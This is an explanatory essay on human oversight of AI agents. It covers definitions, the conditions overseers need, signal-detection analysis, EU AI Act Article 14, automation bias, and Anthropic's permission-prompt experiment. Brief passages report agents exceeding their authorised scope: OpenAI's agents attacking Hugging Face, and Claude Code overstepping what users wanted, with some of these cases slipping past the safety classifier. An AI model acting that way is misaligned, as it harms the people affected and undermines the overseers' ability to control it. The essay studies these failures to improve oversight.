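# Human oversight of increasingly capable AI systems, and what public trust in it depends on

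## What does it mean for people to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it and intervene in its actions so that its risks stay acceptably low. Researchers studied much the same practice for decades in aircraft, nuclear power and factories before lawmakers wrote it into rules for AI. Oversight has become harder as software has moved from answering questions to taking actions. One practical question is whether people can effectively oversee systems that act on their own and keep growing more capable. Another, for everyone who will never oversee these systems themselves, is how far to rely on them and on the companies and governments in charge of them.

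### AI agents

A chatbot built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) gives one output for each request. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. The model receives the goal and a description of the tools, then writes a command, for instance to open a file. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the job ends. Examples in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, include filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. Agents are attractive because users don't have to spell out the steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that, for the same reason, nobody can list in advance everything an agent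 might do or every way it might fail.

Estimates of how long such systems can work unaided vary greatly with the kind of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people and models attempt the same tasks and measures difficulty by how long the people took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The growth appears on work that a computer can check. The models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's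 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents inside the company finished without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The tasks are much shorter if agents must succeed four times in five. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts OpenAI's data in the agents' favour and still arrives at tasks of about 16 minutes, and about nine at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Agents in late 2026 can therefore run alone for a long time, but somebody still has to check whether their work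 is right.

### Watching and having the power to act

Control is the power to determine or change what a system does, including the power to stop it. Oversight uses that power, but having the power is not enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people, who must be trained for it. A customer who happens to notice a wrong price is therefore not an overseer. Overseers monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. They also intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone more senior or having the system retrained. The paper judges how effective oversight is by how far it reduces the likelihood and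 severity of harm, so a company whose fifty reviewers catch nothing does not have effective oversight.

Many writers and some laws use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by when a measure acts and at what level of an organisation. In this scheme, control acts before or during the system's operation and is part of engineering and day-to-day running. Oversight is part of management and policy, or happens after the fact, or both.

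Their examples show that each can exist without the other. The fuel injection in a car engine works far too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by setting its limits beforehand and building them in. This works because the engineers know the system thoroughly and can write down all the situations in which the limits must hold. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, requires a known system and enough feedback from it. Designers have neither when an agent has a loosely worded goal and access to the internet, and they cannot write a complete set of limits for situations they have not imagined.

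In accident reporting, by contrast, an investigator who reconstructs last month's failure learns a good deal about the system but cannot change what it did. These reports are still useful because they give managers a reason to be careful, help prevent a repeat and warn other firms. Some after-the-fact oversight can even repair the damage, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. But oversight meant to prevent harm requires someone who can change what the system does. An alarm is useless if the person who hears it can't act on it, and testers who find a dangerous fault before release have achieved little until someone fixes it.

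When a person watching a system presses the stop button, Manheim and Homewood would call that control, while Gaube and colleagues count it as part of oversight. The broader sense is more common, and Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary depends partly on how one defines the system. An inspector at the end of a production line oversees the system if it consists only of the machines, but is one of its controls if it is the whole factory. Under either definition, it is important to ask separately who can observe the system and who can intervene in it.

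### One job under three arrangements

Suppose a programmer, Ana, asks an AI agent to move an online shop's 40,000 customer addresses into a new database. Partway through, 300 addresses turn out not to fit the new format, and the agent's next command would delete them.

If Ana approves each step, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop, the software displays the command and waits for her answer before running it. She has complete control over this step, and if she reads and understands the command, the addresses survive. But the job may involve hundreds of commands, nearly all of them harmless, and people who click through request after request stop looking closely (Mitchell and colleagues discuss this as "approval fatigue"). Manheim and Homewood describe a worse case, in which an organisation puts a person in the loop only to meet a formal requirement, and the system's builders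 never meant that person's judgement to count.

Ana could instead let the agent run, follow its log on a second screen and step in when something looks wrong. She is then on the loop, and her control depends on timing. The agent deletes the records in a fraction of a second, while she needs several seconds to read the log line. She can protect the remaining records by stopping the agent, but the 300 are gone unless the shop has a backup. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can usefully oversee changes to complex software in real time, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Watching makes more sense where things happen slowly and within fixed limits. Their example is automatic flight guidance, which pilots monitor continuously and which may operate only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions.

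Ana could instead set goals and review results, which makes her a human after the loop. She writes down what she wants, gives the agent a copy of the database to work on, and withholds permission to delete anything. When the agent finishes, she checks what it produced. She exercises nearly all her control before the agent starts and oversees its work only at the end. If she had not thought to withhold that permission and the agent had deleted records, she would find out only if she thought to count them. Whether she could then undo the mistake depends on the job, since she can restore a database from a copy but can't take back an email sent to 40,000 customers.

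In practice people mix these arrangements, for instance by letting an agent run freely but making it pause before anything it cannot reverse. They still tend towards setting goals and reviewing results, because agents produce more logs than anyone reads. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for October. At peak times two thirds of its researchers ran four or more agents at once, and the typical researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, had already described how the work is divided. An automated "research intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up,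 pause or release a system. This is the company's own account, but it does show which decisions OpenAI thinks people should keep.

How much review a result needs also depends on the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided in 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training, but in only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. The code therefore needs closer review than the monitoring.

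### Who does the overseeing

Ana, the user, is closest to the job and the only one likely to notice that these particular addresses matter. The shop, as the deploying organisation, decides which agents its staff may use, which data and permissions the agents get, whether backups exist, and whether Ana has an hour or five minutes for the review. The developer, which trained the model, can test it before release, retrain it or withdraw it, and may see a pattern across thousands of customers that no single customer could recognise. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. The state can oblige the others to act, though it does not see Ana's job. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known case, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk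 AI systems.

Gaube and colleagues classify oversight slightly differently, by what the overseer does, and illustrate it with medicine. A radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who watches the system over many patients, notices that its accuracy is slipping and retrains it is doing systemic oversight. A hospital's compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining is doing compliance oversight. The radiologist would probably never detect a slow decline, and the designer would not help today's patient, so Gaube and colleagues think oversight usually needs more than one layer.

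Some of these levels may be missing. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own machines, and Manheim and Homewood note that the developer then generally has no oversight of what others do with it. Even where all the levels exist, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden falls almost entirely on users, when developers, deployers and users should share it. Companies tell users to double-check the output without giving them the means to do so. In the United States, the government's role is still unsettled. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress, and in the meantime outside evaluators get only the access that company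 policy allows.

### Trust

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system or an institution whose conduct one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a system or institution deserve trust, whether or not it receives any. Perceived control is how far people feel that they, or people answerable to them, decide what a system does. (Psychologists have fuller theories of how these feelings arise.)

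Whether oversight works depends on the overseers and the system, but people's trust in it depends on what they see, what others tell them and how much they feel in control. People can therefore trust oversight that fails or distrust oversight that works. An overseer may feel in control because permission requests keep appearing on her screen, even though she stopped reading them an hour ago. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Companies can encourage the same illusion in outsiders. Manheim and Homewood argue that saying there is a human in the loop shows nothing by itself. A developer also has to explain which risk that person is there to reduce and how the arrangement could fail, and let outsiders review the explanation. Otherwise, outsiders can't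 distinguish the claim from what Manheim and Homewood call "safety-washing".

Real scrutiny can also leave the public with little evidence to judge by. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal evidence and published their main conclusions. But a note at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers outside the company still have to trust METR for much of the assessment. Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

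## What must an overseer have for oversight to work?

Appointing, training and paying an overseer does not ensure that she will prevent anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that she must meet four conditions at the same time. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when. She also needs self-control and intentions that fit the role. The reasoning is that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, she knows which one, she is able to carry it out, and she wants to.

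### One condition missing at a time

Suppose a factory robot swings its arm towards a worker. The supervisor sees it and hits the stop button in time, but the button's cable has come loose. She lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. The right to object is also a pseudo-option in an office where nobody acts on objections. A working button that halts a whole production line at great expense is still a real option, though an unattractive one. The power an overseer needs depends on the system. For software that ranks university applicants, an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier.

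Even with full power to overrule the software, the admissions officer can miss its errors if her screen shows only the final scores. The software might misread German school grades, where 1 is the best mark, and put the strongest German applicants at the bottom. She would correct this at once if she knew, but she lacks epistemic access. She needs to see the applicants' grades and know how the German scale works, but she doesn't need to understand how the software calculates a score.

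Self-control rarely fails alone. It would fail alone if a remote supervisor of driverless taxis saw a car rolling towards a closed level crossing, knew that the stop command worked and wanted to send it, but froze. Sterz and colleagues give a more ordinary case, in which watching the fleet is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. The supervisor then loses epistemic access as well as self-control, because she misses the warning.

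An overseer also needs good intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrules high rankings for people of colour. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to do harm. Ordinary incentives can also distort an overseer's intentions, though less severely. A personnel manager whose job is to invite only the best-scoring candidates has a reason to leave an unfair score alone. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass to avoid explaining herself.

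On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. The supervisor with the loose cable does not meet all three, so she is not responsible for the worker's injury, even if the company's paperwork names her as the person in charge of safety. The racist officer is fully responsible for what he does, but he is still a bad overseer because his intentions are not fitting.

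The four conditions are most useful for finding the right repair. Training might have helped the officer with the German grades, but it can't reconnect a cable. The conditions are less useful for predicting whether an arrangement will work, because their definitions contain words like "sufficient" and "fitting". After any accident, somebody can say that the overseer's knowledge was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool require each condition to different degrees.

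### What overseers can achieve

In the summer of 2025, researchers from several disciplines spent a week on these questions at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the group adopted the four conditions. This is not independent confirmation, because Sterz and some of her co-authors took part. The lawyers in the group added that legal criteria alone cannot determine what counts as sufficient oversight, which also requires a value judgement.

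The framework that came out of the seminar, which Gaube and colleagues published in 2026, distinguishes three things overseers can achieve, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a driverless car that cannot get past roadworks might stop and call a remote operator, who has to leave what she was doing and quickly grasp where the car is, why it called and what she can do. The second is error detection, where the overseer has to notice without being alerted that an output is wrong, and then decide whether to override it.

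Synergy is harder still, because the overseer must correct the wrong outputs and also leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would separately. Imagine a doctor reviewing 100 AI diagnoses, of which 4 are wrong. She corrects all 4 but also overturns 6 correct ones, so patients end up with 6 wrong diagnoses instead of 4. Her error detection was perfect, and she made things worse. (She might still be worth having if the 4 errors were missed cancers and the 6 meant only an unnecessary second scan.)

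Gaube and colleagues also divide epistemic access into three parts that a designer can check separately. The information must be available, the overseer must be able to notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. The German grades could be missing from the officer's screen, buried on its fourth page, or in plain view but misread by an officer who takes a 1 for a fail. When the researchers tried their framework on a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither might take responsibility, which examining one person at a time would miss.

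### Meaningful human control

An older account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one. It starts from a familiar worry about people in the loop, such as a soldier whose task is to push a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The weapon will not fire without him, but he has neither the information nor the options to control what happens.

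Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory adapts work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for their own actions. It has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. They mention a fatal crash in 2016, in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for sky. Everyone involved had good reason to want the car to avoid trucks, but it did not respond to the fact that one was there. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understood the system and was able to influence it. Otherwise, tracing would lead only to someone like the soldier with the button.

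The accounts assess different things. Sterz and colleagues assess a person, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement of people and machine, and Gaube and colleagues assess the harm prevented. A car's fuel injection could satisfy tracking and tracing through its built-in limits, although nobody oversees it while it runs. Conversely, a factory robot that swings at workers fails tracking because it responds to nobody's reasons, but a supervisor with a working stop button can still oversee it effectively. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions and counts of harm are more useful for preventing the next accident, while tracing is more useful for working out who must answer for the last one.

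Researchers disagree even about how to define oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as half of it, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring a system's performance as a separate duty that an overseer may also have. The disagreement matters little in practice, because an overseer can't have epistemic access unless somebody monitors the system.

### Catching errors as signal detection

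Of the three achievements in the Dagstuhl framework, error detection is the easiest to express in numbers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions on uncertain evidence, such as whether they heard a faint sound. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence). Two reviewers with equal sensitivity can get very different results if one reports every oddity and the other waits until she is nearly sure.

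Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer flags 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. She catches 8 harmful actions, misses 2 and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly one in seven of her flags is correct.

Now suppose the developer improves the agent, so that only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The same reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the harmful action and still raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in 60 is right. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, she works for more than eight hours for an 80% chance of preventing one harm. Her judgement is as good as before, but because the agent is safer, her alarms are now nearly always false, and anyone who has to follow them up will be tempted to stop.

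Counting correct decisions would hide the problem. If 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, this reviewer judges about 95% of all the actions correctly, while someone who approves everything unread gets 99% right but misses all 10 harmful ones.

She can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but she will then miss more harmful actions. We can use the theory to calculate how many. Sensitivity, written d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. If her sensitivity stays the same and she cuts false alarms to 1% of harmless actions, her hit rate falls to about 56%. In the first example, that means about 10 false alarms instead of 50, but 4 missed harmful actions instead of 2. If she wants to catch 95% of harmful actions, she has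 to accept about 200 false alarms. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wasted investigation, so it is different for a misplaced comma than for a deleted database. She can improve both rates at once only by raising her sensitivity, for example with better information or more time.

Human biases push the threshold for flagging in both directions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes people flag too little. Algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even over a more accurate machine, makes them flag too much. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, points to these opposite tendencies and says that no general prediction of overseers' reliability is available. A company therefore cannot tell from a rise in overrides alone whether its staff have become better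 at the job or only more suspicious.

The effect of a design change can be just as ambiguous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, describes two possible effects of a longer record of how a system reached its answer. A convincing record could lower the overseer's sensitivity by making errors harder to spot. A longer record could also give the overseer more to verify and lead it to reject more correct work, without changing its sensitivity.

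All these figures require an agreed definition of an error. Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs and note that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because an output can be fair by one standard and unfair by another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and passes its answer to a person. But someone watching an agent needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, because an agent that finds a clever solution will often do something unusual.

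### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 turns some of this into law for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists five abilities that overseers must have. The table below shows how Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their own conditions. The middle column gives examples.

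| What the overseer must be able to do | With software that ranks job applicants | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it starts rejecting everyone over 50 | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Read the application before accepting a low score | Epistemic access, self-control |
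| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "70" is a probability or a rank | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite a candidate whom the software rejected | Causal power, self-control |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Hold back a batch of rejection letters | Causal power, self-control |

The article barely covers fitting intentions, because the law deals with conduct rather than motives, though heavy fines give companies a reason to take oversight seriously. Sterz and colleagues also note that the article's list covers a system's output but not its input, which is where the software went wrong with the German grades. They find it odd that the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion and other biases matter too. Still, the provision may do some good. *Warning people about the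 risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias.

Article 26 also requires the deploying organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. People who use AI privately have no such duty. None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

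The bigger uncertainty is what will count as compliance. The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no error rate overseers must achieve. Technical standards should fill some of the gap, but Langer, Lazar and Baum say standards for testing compliance are still being developed. Courts will have to decide disputed cases. The lawyers at Dagstuhl were also unsure how the article applies to agents, and even whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings.

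### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that it can. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State lets agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm delivers a particular result. A typical case is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial.

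His first claim is that most research finds people unable to do this reliably. His second, which builds on the first, is that requiring human review gives a false sense of security and protects the people who chose the system. If adding a human reviewer makes an algorithm acceptable, an agency can adopt a faulty tool without showing that it belongs in the decision. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved the result.

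The EU's data protection supervisor shares part of this worry. EDPS (2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lists the roles that a human in the loop may play. These include being the person who is liable and signalling that some kind of regulatory work has taken place, and a reviewer can fill either role without catching any errors.

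Green's second claim depends on what would happen without the duty. If agencies would otherwise have to defend their algorithms in public, a token reviewer lets them avoid doing so. But if they would install the same algorithms without one, a weak check may be better than none, provided nobody relies on it too much.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that researchers know some ways to improve oversight. Operators have caught machine errors in real settings. An overseer can form her own opinion before she sees the output, so that the machine's answer does not anchor hers. In another design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. *Design Considerations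 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks for user interfaces that help people oversee highly automated systems, so that companies don't have to automate less.

These are reasons to think that oversight can work, but they don't show that it works in a particular benefits office, which is what Green wants shown. He would let government agencies use algorithms under certain conditions. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the report before the agency could use the system. Well-designed oversight could meet Green's demand for evidence if the agency tests it first.

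Such a test is feasible when errors are common. The Dagstuhl participants suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, and an agency could count hits and false alarms as in the example above. Rare harms are harder to test for. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a trial needs 50,000 actions to include about 50 harmful ones. The agency could plant known errors instead, but reviewers who expect them may look harder than they usually would.

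## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI systems in practice?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a machine takes over, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents. Suppose Ana, the programmer from the online shop, moved databases by hand for years and now leaves the job to an agent. After a while she forgets which address formats cause trouble and what is in the tables. The agent handles the routine cases, so the shop needs her only for the unusual ones, which call for her old skill.

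### How attention and skill fail

Automation bias has the clearest numbers of the mechanisms behind this irony. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated aid misled them or missed a problem. Both the radiologists and the pilots had access to the evidence they needed and were free to disagree with the machine.

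A better AI system can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. People also make the opposite mistake of discounting correct AI advice.

Anchoring is a related bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may have trusted the machine, or may have started from its answer and adjusted it too little. Writing down her own reading first would protect her from anchoring, but it would not stop her from deferring to the machine afterwards.

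An overseer can also lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is going on around the system and what it implies. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents and become "cognitively distant" from the code, so that even simple faults are hard to find. These developers take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The research describes how they work but does not measure how many faults they miss.

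The evidence that overseers lose skill is weaker still. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining vigilance and critical thinking among people who use AI for long periods. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, but brain recordings don't measure whether the writers could still spot a bad argument. The World Economic Forum piece raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. Neither text gives a figure for how much skill overseers lose, or how fast.

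### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis to test whether a person and an AI together do better than either one alone. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

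The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. A plausible explanation is that people who know more than the AI can tell when its advice is good, while people who know less overrule it at the wrong moments. Organisations tend to give AI the tasks it does well, and human reviewers are most likely to make the results worse on those tasks.

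Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters also measure how the AI performs alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular office or hospital. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and the researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage as what they call a sanity check.

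People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers. Both results are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Still, the first result suggests that asking a person to check everything the AI does may be a poor use of that person's time.

All these experiments score average performance, which reveals little about rare disasters, so we also need to know how often people catch dangerous actions.

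### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, which sells the product involved, a programming agent called Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

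A high approval rate does not prove that anyone has stopped reading. If 97 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran.)

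The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides which actions to allow, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
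| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. Having a tester check commands after the classifier would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943. This weakens the hope that a human will catch what an automatic filter lets through.

Approval fatigue appeared within a single session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have stopped reading (a loss of sensitivity, in signal detection terms), or they may have kept reading but become more lenient after dozens of harmless requests (a change in threshold). We can't tell which, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands.

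Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. An agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval can run for hours, and Anthropic reports in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The company made auto mode the default for most subscribers that month and announced in October that it would extend it to most Claude apps. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, since the code was not their own. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the result is awkward for Anthropic because manual approval had been its own default safeguard. I put more weight on the size of the gap than on the exact percentages, at least until someone without a commercial interest repeats the experiment.

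The classifier makes mistakes too. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported testing it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let about nine (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review such changes themselves, though few of its testers reviewed carefully.

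### Where people do push back

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, but 3% of its permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language, is shown once, and concerns something the user cares about. Many of the rejections are probably matters of taste, such as preferring another design, so the 39% figure is evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

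Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

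That reading is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may do more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted how often users failed to interrupt a mistake when they should have.

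The agent also does part of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they don't protect against mistakes it fails to detect.

Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people work with Claude outside programming, using data that Anthropic (2026) opened to outside groups. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people directed the work and Claude supported them. They usually reworked what Claude wrote before using it. More than half of the conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read them to check. Still, people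 who rework a text have at least engaged with it, unlike most people who click "approve".

### When output outgrows review

Programmers have long checked each other's work through pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

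The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people wrote comments fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

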